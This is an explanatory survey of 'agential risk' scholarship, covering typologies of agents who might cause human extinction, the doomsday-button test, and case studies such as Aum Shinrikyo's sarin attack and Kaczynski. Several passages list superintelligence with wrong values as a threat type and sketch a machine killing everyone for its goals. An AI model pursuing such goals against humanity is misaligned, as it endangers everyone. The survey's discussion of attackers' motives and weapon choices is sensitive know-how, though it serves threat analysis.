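# Agential Risk: Who Might Want to End Humanity, and How Scholars Classify Them

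## What is agential risk?

Agential risk is the risk from agents who would cause an existential catastrophe, intentionally or by mistake, if they had the means. The idea belongs to existential risk studies, a young academic field concerned with events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most researchers in the field study hazards such as asteroids, engineered viruses, nuclear arsenals and advanced AI. Those who work on agential risk study who might set off such a hazard, what these people want, how many of them exist, and how likely everyone else is to set one off by mistake. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who signed early papers "Phil Torres", named the subject in 2016 and has written much of the literature.

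### Existential risk

The field's central term, "existential risk", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applies it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) divides these into extinction risks, which would kill everyone, and stagnation risks, which would leave survivors in severe deprivation with no way out. Torres compares stagnation to life in present-day North Korea or in the Paleolithic. A collapse of civilisation counts as stagnation if nobody ever manages to rebuild.

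A global catastrophe is existential only if its damage is permanent. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not be existential if the survivors eventually recovered. Torres (2016) insists on this distinction in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* because far more agents could want a global catastrophe than could want extinction or a permanent collapse.

The stagnation half is the contested one, because what counts as ruined potential depends on what humanity ought to become. Bostrom's early work leaned on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Beard and Torres (2024) explain in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that his scheme therefore counts human survival without ever reaching a "posthuman" stage as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that defining existential risk by lost value ties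 the field to one group's values.

This objection matters in practice for agential risk because the definition determines who counts as dangerous. Torres includes "dominionist" Christians in the United States, who want government by biblical law, and Islamists who reject violence, reasoning that a worldwide theocracy would permanently end democracy and open scientific inquiry. A reader with other values might remove these groups or add others. Extinction is an easier criterion to apply because people can agree on whether it has happened even if they disagree about how bad it would be.

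### The field before 2016

Torres traces existential risk studies back to the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 book *The End of the World*. Beard and Torres treat Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees as forerunners and date the start of the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), Rees put the odds of civilisation surviving the century at about fifty-fifty. His estimate drew a lot of attention, but Beard and Torres consider it of little scientific value.

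Researchers in this period mostly sorted risks by cause. They traced a chain of events, such as from a nuclear exchange to firestorms to soot in the stratosphere to famine, and looked for a point where they could interrupt it. They treated malicious people as one more trigger. Torres complains that researchers mentioned "terrorists", "psychopaths", "hate groups" and "malevolent governments" but said almost nothing about how these differ. Torres also points out that Bostrom's paper includes several taxonomies of risk but no taxonomy of agents.

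The complaint is fair, with some exceptions, which Torres grants. Historians and political scientists had studied states at length, and several authors had written about superintelligent AI, though they tended to treat it as a technology. Philosophers had also long worried about omnicide, the deliberate killing of all human beings. In 1983 John Somerville founded a society to prevent "nuclear omnicide", where the agents were governments with arsenals. Nobody had examined small groups or individuals in any detail, as they had seemed unimportant while only governments could do that much damage.

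### The agent-tool coupling

Torres's main claim in 2016 was that a dangerous technology does nothing until somebody uses it. Torres defines a tool as any technology that can serve somebody's purposes, and an agent as anything that can decide for itself what to do, whatever it is made of, so a sufficiently capable AI is an agent. Harm from a tool requires an "agent-tool coupling". For example, someone has to engineer the pathogen or launch the missile. The scheme excludes supervolcanoes and the direct effects of climate change, although Torres expects climate change to raise the risk from agents by making conflict more likely. Torres also says there may be "one or two exceptions" to the rule that tools need agents, but doesn't name them.

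A thought experiment shows why risk depends on who has access to dangerous technologies as well as on the technologies themselves. World X contains many technologies that could wipe out its dominant species, but the members of that species are compassionate and almost never violent. World Y contains only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. We would expect Y to destroy itself first, despite having fewer weapons. In *Who would destroy the world?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2016) adds that the violent world is still the worse place to live even when only a quarter of its population can get a weapon and nearly everyone in the peaceful world can.

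This shows that a count of weapons is a poor measure of danger. It shows less about the actual world, where populations are mixed, because it gives each population a single temperament. If ten billion people each held a world-ending weapon and almost all of them were gentle, the outcome would still depend on the few who were not. As access widens, a population's extremes matter more relative to its average character. Rees made roughly this point when he said of ill-disposed individuals with such power that "just one could be too many", in a lecture reported in Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction* (2006).

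Torres argues that knowledge of agents suggests extra ways to reduce the risk. This is a reply to the objection that technology deserves more attention, because people have changed very little in the past 30,000 years while their technologies have changed enormously. Different people would choose different weapons. Someone who wanted to abolish suffering by abolishing humanity would need a weapon that killed everyone, because a partly successful attack would leave more suffering behind. Torres suggests self-replicating microscopic machines. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who wanted to bring down industrial civilisation but did not wish for human extinction, would have had reason to avoid a weapon that consumed the biosphere and to prefer a pathogen or a nuclear bomb. These pairings are guesses, and nobody has built the machines, but an intelligence agency with limited staff could use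 better guesses of this kind to decide whom to watch and which weapons to look for.

### Terror and error

Torres also took from Rees's book the distinction between terror, in which the agent intends the catastrophe, and error, in which the agent does not, though the result may be identical.

Intent here means intent to bring about the *existential* outcome, so error includes many malicious acts. A doomsday cult might accidentally release its pathogen while preparing an attack. A terrorist might try to design a virus that spares the vaccinated but produce one that kills everyone. A government trying to win a war might misjudge how many missiles to fire and cause a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail around the world. Torres classes all these cases as error, along with innocent mistakes, such as when a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease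 Control and Prevention contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with the deadly H5N1 bird flu.

Torres suspects that error is a greater danger than deliberate attack. *Error and Terror*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), makes the argument most fully. It starts from the premise that far more people might destroy the world by accident than on purpose, because the first group includes everyone in the second as well as a great many well-meaning people.

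The rest is probability. Suppose *n* people each hold a doomsday button, and each has an independent chance *p* of pressing it by accident in a given period. The chance that at least one of them presses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Torres works through two cases:

- Only 500 people in a world of 10 billion have a button, and each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance of catastrophe within the decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or a little over 99%.
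- All 10 billion people have a button, and each has a 0.000001% chance of error. The expected number of accidental presses is 100, and the chance that nobody slips is practically zero.

The risk in the 500-person case would fall below 1% per decade only if each holder's chance of a slip fell to about one in 50,000.

The model's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are invented. It assumes that every button press works, and it leaves out the safeguards an engineer would add, such as a safety catch, a second key, or a way to stop a disaster that has begun. Laboratory accidents show that trained people in regulated buildings make mistakes, but no accident so far has come close to killing everyone.

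Error is also not necessarily the greater risk just because more people could err. A careful person may have a one in 100 million chance of pressing the button, while a person who wants to press it almost certainly will. In Torres's case of 10 billion buttons, the careful majority would produce about 100 accidental presses. A hundred determined people, or one in every 100 million, would produce about as many deliberate ones. The comparison therefore depends on how common such people are, which is an empirical question that the point about sets cannot answer.

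Error and terror also need different remedies. Torres notes that good character seems unrelated to avoiding mistakes, so a campaign to make people kinder would not prevent accidents. Later work concentrates on terror. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) describes agential risk as arising when agents "willing to destroy the world" have the technology to do it, a description that excludes accidents.

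### The doomsday-button test

To identify who belongs on the terror side, Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has a doomsday button, and asks who would press it deliberately. Everyone would be equally capable of causing doomsday, without having to buy equipment, learn microbiology or avoid the police, so only their motives would distinguish them.

According to Torres, an agent who would press an extinction button on purpose must be both "suicidal", meaning that they don't value their own survival after the catastrophe, and "omnicidal", meaning that they want every other human being dead. Most violent actors fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Al-Qaeda wanted Western forces out of Muslim lands and needed Muslims to be living there afterwards. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. North Korea's leaders may dream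 of world domination, but a nuclear winter would defeat that aim. Even suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots don't qualify, because they die so that their own side can survive. Torres calls this shared aim "post-conflict group preservation" and also finds it in Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer who thought he was saving his country from Muslim immigration.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) raises the same puzzle about terrorists. If they are political actors who are rational by their own standards, they have no obvious reason to destroy themselves, the people they claim to represent and the society they hope to influence. Kallenborn and Ackerman think a few kinds of belief could give them one, and classifying those beliefs is the next step in the subject.

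Someone could try to permanently cripple civilisation without wanting to die or wanting anyone else dead, so a much wider range of political and religious programmes could lead to stagnation than to extinction.

Excluding states and political terrorists seems fairly well justified, with two reservations. First, the exclusion is based on the aims of a state or movement, but the individual who commands a state's weapons may have different aims. Second, the suicidal condition leaves out some groups that could still cause human extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened. Its members meant to survive, so they don't meet the condition, but if they had succeeded and the band had then died out, humanity would have gone extinct.

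Torres does not apply the test consistently either. The *Bulletin* article gives the Islamic State as an example of a group that would not want to destroy the world, because it hoped to rule the Middle East. *Agential Risks*, published four months earlier, lists the same group among movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide".

The inconsistency is understandable because the test concerns a choice that nobody has ever faced. Analysts can often rule an agent out from its stated goals, but they have to guess when ruling one in, and no observation could show the guess to be wrong. Torres supposes that Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, had come to hate the whole world as they hated their schoolmates, and judges it plausible that they would then have pressed the button. For James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery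 Channel's headquarters in 2010 and demanded an end to human births, the verdict is "Yes, probably", but the button imagined for him sterilises people and kills no one. Kaczynski "probably would have pushed" a third sort of button, one that ends civilisation.

The button test also removes most of the obstacles to acting on a wish to end humanity. A real attempt would take long preparation and probably several accomplices, with many chances to lose heart, whereas one person could press a button in a bad moment. The test may therefore pick out many people who would never have carried out a plot.

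What people say is also an uncertain guide. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a review of this literature, the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and concluded that although they talked of apocalypse, they expected to survive it and hold power in Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola, who said he would press a button and sacrifice himself without hesitating if "millions of people would die". His willingness to die meets the suicidal condition, but millions of deaths would leave billions of people alive.

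## How have scholars classified people who might want to end humanity?

Between 2016 and 2023 Torres published several lists of agents who might end humanity if they had the means, and Kallenborn and Ackerman published a separate list of terrorist groups. Many of the same names appear in all of these lists. The lists differ in whether they sort agents by type, beliefs or desired outcome, and this affects who is included.

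### Torres's lists from 2016 to 2018

Torres's first list, from February 2016, has four types of agent that might want to wipe out humanity or permanently disable civilisation: artificial intelligence, suicidal people with "a death wish for humanity", ecoterrorists, and apocalyptic religious groups. Six months later, in *Agential Risks*, Torres expanded it to five:

- Superintelligence, meaning a machine that thinks better than humans do and pursues goals of its own.
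- Idiosyncratic actors, who have private reasons for wanting humanity or civilisation gone, such as a grudge.
- Ecoterrorists, who want to remove people or industry for the sake of the rest of nature.
- Religious terrorists, above all apocalyptic groups, which expect an imminent end of the present world.
- Rogue states, which might impose a permanent tyranny on everyone.

The types on this list are defined in different ways. Superintelligence and states are kinds of entity, ecoterrorists and religious terrorists are defined by their beliefs, and the idiosyncratic type covers everyone else. Torres did not claim that the list was complete, but wanted researchers to study each type separately, as they already do with nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

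The distinction between extinction and stagnation is separate from the division into five types. States appear only under stagnation. Torres imagines North Korea growing into a world government, or a demagogue seizing a benevolent world government that had developed out of the United Nations or the European Union. Ecoterrorists appear under both extinction and stagnation, since some want to eliminate humanity and others want to end industry.

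Torres further divides active apocalyptic groups into movements that have advocated something close to omnicide and movements that have advocated mass suicide. His examples of the second kind are Heaven's Gate, an American UFO religion whose 39 members killed themselves in 1997, and the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a Ugandan sect. The Ugandan case fits badly because, by Torres's own account, the sect "slaughtered" 778 people after a failed prophecy. Torres knew of no notable group that combined the two tendencies, so in 2016 the religious type had no clear example of a group that would pass the doomsday-button test.

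Superintelligence poses a different problem for the classification because it could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead, and so would not be omnicidal in Torres's sense. Torres relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, might kill everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. Torres included superintelligence anyway to correct the habit of treating advanced AI purely as a technology. Torres adds that a programmer who deliberately built a malevolent machine would also be an agential risk, but the list has no category for such a programmer, who would need some further motive to fall under one of the other types.

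In the December 2016 *Bulletin* article, Torres set most states aside and added negative utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Torres suggested that some types of agent, including negative utilitarians, might become dangerous only once world-destroying technologies were widely available.

Two papers followed in 2018, *Agential Risks and Information Hazards* and *Who Would Destroy the World?* According to *Who shapes global risk*, one of them supplies a framework and the other the examples to fill it, and together they give six types:

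- apocalyptic terrorists
- misguided moral actors
- radical ecoterrorists
- idiosyncratic actors
- machine superintelligence with the wrong values
- belligerent extraterrestrials

The four human types differ by motive. The button in the 2018 framework instantly kills every human being. This is probably why the framework no longer includes rogue states, which had been listed only as possible causes of stagnation.

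"Misguided moral actors" is an odd label. It refers mainly to negative utilitarians, and *Who shapes global risk* explains that "misguided" means not accepting the long-term, transhumanist consequences of classical utilitarianism (the traditional kind, which counts happiness as well as suffering). The label therefore depends on judging one moral theory by the standards of a rival. A reader who rejects both theories could keep the category but would want another name for it.

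### Kallenborn and Ackerman's three ideologies

Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss individuals first and do not sort them into types. They consider it nearly certain that, among about 8 billion people, a few will come to see killing everyone as the solution to their troubles. They mention people whose depression or trauma turns into hatred of everyone, people who have delusions of being instructed to end the world, and people with private belief systems that are internally consistent. This might suggest that research on motives is pointless, because somebody will always have the motive.

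Kallenborn and Ackerman resist that conclusion because a lone person would currently find it much harder to cause existential harm than a group would. The members of a group usually all need to want roughly the same thing. People join violent movements for many reasons, including family obligation, a love affair or a taste for thrills, but few if any of these would make someone go along with destroying the world. That leaves ideology, which they treat as a system of prescriptive beliefs designed to be shared. Far fewer ideologies than private motives point towards extinction, so their list for groups is short, with three entries.

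Cathartic utopianism is the belief that the present, corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. It can arise in extreme readings of the major religions, in new religious movements and in some UFO groups. Some believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Others accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal will remain. Kallenborn and Ackerman regard only activist believers as dangerous, because passive believers prepare themselves and wait for outside forces to destroy the world.

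Extreme environmentalism is the belief that humankind, or at least human civilisation, must end so that other animals and the biosphere can flourish. It draws on deep ecology, the philosophy that humans are not the measure of value and that other living things have intrinsic worth, sometimes as much as people or more.

The third ideology is strong negative utilitarianism, under which ending all human life could count as altruism. Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any non-state actor explicitly adopt it. They include it because it offers an apparently noble reason for killing everyone, and because many apocalyptic doctrines contain a similar idea of destroying the world to save it, though those doctrines put more emphasis on what comes afterwards.

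The argument for treating groups separately seems right, but it assumes that members know the group's real aim. A leader could hide that aim and recruit people for a lesser cause. Aum Shinrikyo may be a mild case of this gap between leader and members. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe the sect must incite the apocalypse, whereas the members Juergensmeyer interviewed expected a nuclear war started by others and hoped to survive it. The argument also depends on current technology. If one person could end humanity alone, the unclassified individuals would become the main concern, and we would learn little about them from the three ideologies.

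### Sorting by goal

Torres's earlier work asked who the dangerous agents are and what moves them. In 2023 Torres proposed a typology based on what they are trying to achieve, with four possible goals:

1. killing a large portion of the human population
2. destroying civilisation
3. triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war
4. causing human extinction

Torres describes goals as an axis "largely orthogonal" to motives, meaning that neither does much to predict the other. A motive is a reason for acting, and a goal is the outcome the agent wants. People with the same motive can have different goals. Concern for wild nature led Linkola to talk of millions of deaths, Kaczynski to want the end of industrial society, and the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that regards humans as an alien species on Earth, to call for human extinction. People with different motives can also share a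 goal. A negative utilitarian, a member of the Gaia Liberation Front and a teenager who hates everybody could all want humanity extinct.

The word "largely" is needed because some combinations of motive and goal make little sense. Killing only some people would not serve a strict negative utilitarian's purpose, so the fourth goal is more or less the only one that fits. An apocalyptic war appeals mostly to people who believe something good will follow it.

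An analyst trying to guess an attacker's choice of weapon needs both axes, because the goal determines how many people the weapon must kill and the motive determines what it must spare. According to *Who shapes global risk*, the Gaia Liberation Front favours a pandemic that infects only humans because its members consider mass suicide impractical and nuclear war too destructive. A negative utilitarian with the same goal would not share their reason for protecting the biosphere, and might have a reason to destroy it if wild animals suffer too. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that RISE planned to repopulate the planet with its own members, which ruled out any weapon that left the Earth uninhabitable.

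Sorting by goal also widens the subject. Only the fourth goal amounts to omnicide, while the other three could stop at the recoverable global catastrophes that Torres had set aside in 2016. The 2023 typology therefore includes agents who would never press an extinction button but might do enormous damage. This makes it more realistic, since such agents are easier to find. Torres gives historical examples for all four goals, which nobody can do for all six of the 2018 types. But inclusion in the typology no longer implies that an agent wants everyone dead.

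Torres notes that these goals are not mutually exclusive, though many agents have only one as their *ultimate* goal. Extinction would accomplish the first two goals along the way, and an apocalyptic war could be a means to any of the others. An investigator who found a half-built pathogen could not tell from the pathogen alone whether its maker wanted to thin out humanity, bring down civilisation or kill everyone. The investigator would need to know what the maker had said or written, which is the same evidence that analysts use to identify motives.

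| Scheme | Sorts by | Categories | Categories with no known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres, August 2016 | Kind of agent and belief, mixed | Superintelligence; idiosyncratic actors; ecoterrorists; religious terrorists; rogue states | Superintelligence |
| Torres, 2018 | Motive, with non-human agents added | Apocalyptic terrorists; misguided moral actors; radical ecoterrorists; idiosyncratic actors; machine superintelligence; belligerent extraterrestrials | Machine superintelligence; extraterrestrials |
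| Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023 | Ideology that a group can share | Cathartic utopianism; extreme environmentalism; strong negative utilitarianism | Strong negative utilitarianism |
| Torres, 2023 | Goal | Mass killing; destroying civilisation; global violence or apocalyptic war; extinction | None |

### Aum Shinrikyo, Kaczynski and Harris

The classification of three well-known attackers depends heavily on which scheme is used. Where a scheme's creators did not classify an attacker, the classification below follows from their definitions.

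Scholars label Aum Shinrikyo in much the same way. It is a religious terrorist group in Torres's 2016 list, an apocalyptic one under the 2018 terms, and a case of cathartic utopianism for Kallenborn and Ackerman. Classified by goal, it belongs under apocalyptic war. The disagreement is over whether it wanted everyone dead. Torres put Aum among the near-omnicidal movements, but also reported in the same passage the sect's teaching that people "with great karma" and those under its protection would survive. Cathartic utopianism suits Aum better because that category explicitly allows for a surviving elect. Aum should probably fail the strict 2018 test, since an extinction button would have killed the elect as well.

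The same doubt applies to James Ellison, whom *Who shapes global risk* gives as an example of the apocalyptic type of 2018. Ellison led The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, a far-right American militia, and thought that a race war between white Europeans and everyone else would bring about the Second Coming. Since a race war is supposed to have a winning side, it is hard to see why he would press a button that killed both sides, unless he expected God to step in first.

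Ted Kaczynski's classification varies more between schemes. In 2016 Torres classed him as an ecoterrorist on the stagnation side, and Kallenborn and Ackerman put him under extreme environmentalism while saying that he would have been satisfied with sending humanity back to the Stone Age. The 2018 category of radical ecoterrorists, as *Who shapes global risk* describes it, covers people who believe that the Earth would be better off without humans. Kaczynski did not believe this, so he falls outside the definition, although he is one of the first people named in discussions of the type. He fits best in the goal typology, because one of its four headings is destroying civilisation, which was his stated aim. He is also a slightly awkward example for Kallenborn and Ackerman, because he was a lone bomber and their three ideologies are meant to explain groups.

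Torres classified Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine attackers, as an idiosyncratic actor in both earlier schemes, but for different reasons. In February 2016 Torres described school shooters as having no ultimate aim beyond killing and then dying. By August Torres was attributing the Columbine attack to revenge on bullies and asking what would have happened if the hatred had spread to the whole world. *Who shapes global risk* instead cites Harris's diaries, in which he wrote of wanting to kill mankind. On that evidence, he is the only one of the three who belongs under extinction in the goal typology. If the diaries were bravado, his goal was to kill a few hundred people at a school, and he doesn't belong in the typology.

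Harris resembles the individuals whom Kallenborn and Ackerman leave unclassified, particularly someone who commits murder-suicide on the scale of the planet. None of their three ideologies fits him. He did have a partner, and two people who share a hatred can apparently plan an attack together without much of an ideology. This is only a small exception to Kallenborn and Ackerman's rule, since they had groups of at least several people in mind.

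The schemes are therefore least informative about the attacker who most explicitly wished for extinction. Aum and Kaczynski, the two with developed ideologies, are easy to classify by belief, but neither clearly wanted everyone dead.

### Overlaps, gaps and empty categories

The motive types overlap. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder, flattened buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004. He is one of Torres's models for the idiosyncratic actor because his quarrel was over zoning, but he also said that God had asked him to do it, which, taken literally, would make him a religious attacker. Torres reports that some scholars regard radical environmentalism itself as a new religious movement, and that Kaczynski advocated a "wilderness religion". Kallenborn and Ackerman classify RISE as an environmental group, but its plan to purge a corrupt world and leave a chosen few to start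 again matches their description of cathartic utopianism almost exactly.

This kind of overlap between categories does little harm in a watch list, because an agent with two labels is still on the list. It matters more for prevention. Someone trying to persuade a member to leave RISE would need to know whether the member was drawn by concern for nature or by the promise of belonging to a chosen few.

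Missing motives are a more serious problem. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe an imagined future in which the wish to destroy humanity becomes more common, and they give four motives for it. One is to end an endless cycle of unhappiness, which corresponds to negative utilitarianism. The other three fit less well:

- Some people want justice for unforgivable evils. Where the evil is harm to the environment, the extreme environmentalists come close, but Critch and Tsimerman also mention genocide and oppression. Someone who thought that humanity deserved death for its genocides would not be trying to save the biosphere or to reach a better world.
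- Some want to give AI a "fresh start" without humanity's flaws. These would be violent successionists, a successionist being a person who would welcome the replacement of humanity by machines.
- Some enjoy power over others and see killing everyone as its fullest expression. This motive might also appear in a malevolent head of state, whom the later schemes leave out along with states in general.

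The passage is a scenario and gives no evidence that such people exist in any number. But an analyst using the 2018 list would have to file all three kinds of people, except perhaps the environmental avengers, under "idiosyncratic", a category that already includes both school shooters and a man with a bulldozer. Torres considered this category especially worrying because it arguably has the most potential members. If so, the classification is least informative about the type of agent that may be most common.

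Traditional utilitarianism may be another gap. The philosopher Simon Knutsson raised it in an online comment on a list of people who had voiced "omnicidal urges", apparently Torres's 2018 survey. According to a footnote in the list, classical utilitarianism, taken to its extreme, could arguably create an existential risk. Knutsson replied that the main danger was a duty to kill all of us in order to spread well-being beyond Earth. This would be omnicide, but it need not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because intelligent life from Earth could still flourish. If a typology counts negative utilitarians as a threat because of what their theory seems to imply, then to be consistent it should apply the same test to other theories. Knutsson guessed that one could make a similar case from the list-maker's own moral views.

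Some categories have no known members. The 2018 list includes extraterrestrials and superintelligent machines because they are conceivable, though *Who shapes global risk* notes that we can only speculate about their aims. Some living philosophers accept strong negative utilitarianism, but in 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent actor who had adopted it. The closest case since then is the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which *Who shapes global risk* links to efilism, a view that originated online and holds that all sentient life should end because of the suffering it contains. That case involved one bomber rather than a group, and efilism is a different doctrine from negative utilitarianism, though both treat suffering as a reason for ending life.

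A category might also be empty because of how researchers look for members. Knutsson pointed out that a list of people who have *expressed* omnicidal urges omits those who have the same wish but keep quiet, and those whose morality implies that killing everyone would be right but who have never said so. People in the first group may be planning something, while many in the second hold principles whose consequences they have never worked out and would refuse to act on. Researchers who collect manifestos and diaries will find few people from either group and many people who like to shock others.

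## Do apocalyptic religious groups want everyone to die?

Religious groups that expect the end of the world are on nearly every list of people who might cause it. Whether such a group counts as omnicidal depends on whether it believes it must help bring about the end and whether it expects anyone to survive.

### Passive and active belief

Belief in an approaching end is common. Torres cites Pew Research Center polls in which 41% of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and 83% of people in Afghanistan expected the Mahdi, the messianic figure of Islamic prophecy, to return in their lifetime. Almost all of these people are passive believers, who leave the timing and the destruction to God, but active believers think they have a part to play. *Apocalypse Soon*, an article about active believers, borrows the historian Richard Landes's term "active cataclysmic"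 for their outlook. It says that some of them feel a duty to bring about Armageddon or create the conditions for it.

Most apocalyptic prophecies leave some people alive: the faithful, a chosen race, or a few enlightened people. A group that expects to be among the survivors does not want everyone dead, even if it wants billions dead. An omnicidal group would have to try to bring about the end and want no survivors, even among its own members. Believers can meet either condition without the other, as the best-known groups have done.

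### What Aum Shinrikyo taught

Aum Shinrikyo dominates discussion of the subject, although *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) counts it among the smaller and less successful of Japan's new religions. Shoko Asahara, a partly blind yoga teacher, founded it in 1987, mixing Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas. At its peak it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, fewer than 3,000 of them full-time devotees, and perhaps 30,000 in Russia.

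By the spring of 1990, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum Shinrikyō had given up the idea of saving everyone and held that only mass destruction could purify the world. In 1991 Asahara was calling Armageddon inevitable, by which he meant a third world war with nuclear weapons, poison gas, epidemics and famine. Juergensmeyer (2000), in *Terror in the Mind of God*, traces the prophecy to the Bible and the sixteenth-century astrologer Nostradamus, and says Asahara added conspirators to it, including Freemasons and the CIA. Asahara promised that the sect's elect would survive the war and "create a new and transcendent human world".

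Asahara also had a doctrine that excused killing. *Phowa* is a Tibetan practice for guiding the consciousness of a dying person. In Asahara's version, people with a lot of bad karma were better off dead, because living longer would only add to it, and a guru or advanced disciple who killed them was doing them a favour. Scholars of Tibetan Buddhism told Juergensmeyer they doubted that any authentic text contains this teaching. The doctrine has no obvious limit, because if bad karma makes death a mercy and nearly everyone has bad karma, then nearly everyone should die.

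### Did Aum want survivors?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, thought Asahara had drawn more or less that conclusion. Lifton called his book on the sect *Destroying the World to Save It*. He told the Buddhist magazine *Tricycle* that Aum sought to cleanse the world of defilement by destroying it, and that it was capable of insisting that everyone must die. He added that not all members believed this in such stark terms, and that Asahara pressed the idea harder as he became more unstable.

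Those who doubt that Aum Shinrikyo wanted everyone to die usually cite Juergensmeyer's finding that members expected to survive and to hold power in Japan. The evidence in his book is narrower. The two officials and the bookshop volunteers he met talked mainly about their trust in Asahara. The hope of surviving comes from Asahara's published prophecies and from one former member, whom Juergensmeyer calls Takeshi Nakamura. Nakamura also said that Asahara wanted to rule Japan. He had joined in January 1995, two months before the subway attack, and left soon after it because a local director had slighted him. His account is good evidence of what the sect told new recruits, but not of what its leaders were planning.

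But Lifton's own interviews support the same reading. Several former members described to him a vision of burning cities falling into the sea while a small group of Aum practitioners meditated quietly in a corner. They also believed that after Armageddon they would pass on the truth to the rest of the world, which implies that other people would survive. Lifton said Aum thought it compassionate to kill "ordinary people like you and me", meaning people outside the sect. Asahara taught that almost everyone was beyond saving, and that his followers were the exception. The two scholars therefore disagree less than their reputations suggest.

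This exception is small, since forty thousand people would have been less than a thousandth of one per cent of the world's population in 1995. But a group that wants even a few survivors does not want human extinction, and this affects the means it can use. Aum needed a catastrophe that some people could survive by sheltering somewhere.

### What the Tokyo attack was for

On 20 March 1995 five of Asahara's followers punctured bags of sarin, a nerve agent, on trains converging on Kasumigaseki station in central Tokyo. They killed 13 people, by Kallenborn and Ackerman's count, and injured thousands. Torres describes the attack as an attempt to start a chain of events that would lead to the apocalypse.

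Lifton told Shainberg that the sect improvised the subway attack after learning that a police raid was coming. He said it had really been planning to spray sarin over Tokyo from a helicopter that November to start a third world war. That plan is better evidence of Asahara's aims than the subway attack, which was never going to start a war.

Nakamura offered Juergensmeyer three other motives for the attack: Asahara wanted to control Japan like a king, he felt trapped by the police and wished to go out "with a bang", and he wanted to look like a saviour whose prophecies came true. The last motive has some support, because a few months before the attack the sect had published a book in which Asahara predicted a sarin attack and named Kasumigaseki as the only subway station that could serve as a shelter. Nakamura and his colleagues, who did not know that their leaders were responsible, took the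 attack as the start of Armageddon. Some suspected that the Japanese government had gassed its own people to hide an American takeover.

These motives could all have been present together. None of them involves killing everyone, and most require survivors, because a king needs subjects and a prophet needs people to admit that he was right. Only the wish to go out with a bang might fit a man who no longer cared who survived.

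### Other groups

The other groups that analysts mention alongside Aum are further from omnicide. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord belonged to Christian Identity, a white supremacist movement with its own reading of the Bible. In *Religious Terrorism*, Gregg quotes a description of groups influenced by the movement, which hoped a racial holy war would bring an "Aryan victory" and put white men back in charge. That goal is genocidal, but the people who held it plainly intended to survive and benefit.

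Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014, had a more detailed timetable. Torres reports that its members believed their caliph was the eighth of twelve before the end. They expected to defeat "Roman" (Western) forces at the Syrian town of Dabiq. Part of the victorious army would then take Constantinople, the Antichrist would appear and Jesus would descend in Damascus. Finally, God would judge unbelievers and send them to hell. In this prophecy God ends the world, while the group's own task was to fight and govern, which required living Muslims.

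Members of Heaven's Gate believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that they could escape by leaving their bodies and boarding a spacecraft behind the Hale-Bopp comet. The 39 who killed themselves expected everyone who stayed behind to die, but they had no plan to cause those deaths and no apparent wish to hurt outsiders. Kallenborn and Ackerman list the group with Aum under cathartic utopianism, but its apocalyptic belief was of the passive strain, which they consider harmless.

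### Has any group combined suicide with omnicide?

Torres observed in 2016 that no notable group had wanted everyone to die, and later events don't seem to have changed this. Kallenborn and Ackerman's three examples of cathartic utopianism, published in 2023, are all twentieth-century groups. The deadliest new case is probably the sect of Paul Mackenzie, a Kenyan preacher whose followers starved to death in the Shakahola forest to meet Jesus. Investigators began to find the graves in 2023 and eventually recovered more than 400 bodies. The victims were the sect's own members, including many children, and there is no sign of a plan to harm anyone else. Torres's observation covers only known groups, and a small sect could hold an omnicidal doctrine without scholars noticing.

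Torres thinks the ideas needed for such a doctrine already exist, and two groups active in the 1990s support this view. Aum believed that killing people did them good, and Heaven's Gate believed that its own members were better off without bodies. A leader who applied both ideas to everyone would have a religious argument for true omnicide, in which only souls would survive. Torres also expects apocalyptic movements to multiply as the climate worsens, since people often turn to supernatural explanations when a crisis threatens their identity and ordinary means can't solve it. If so, more leaders will have the chance to combine the two ideas.

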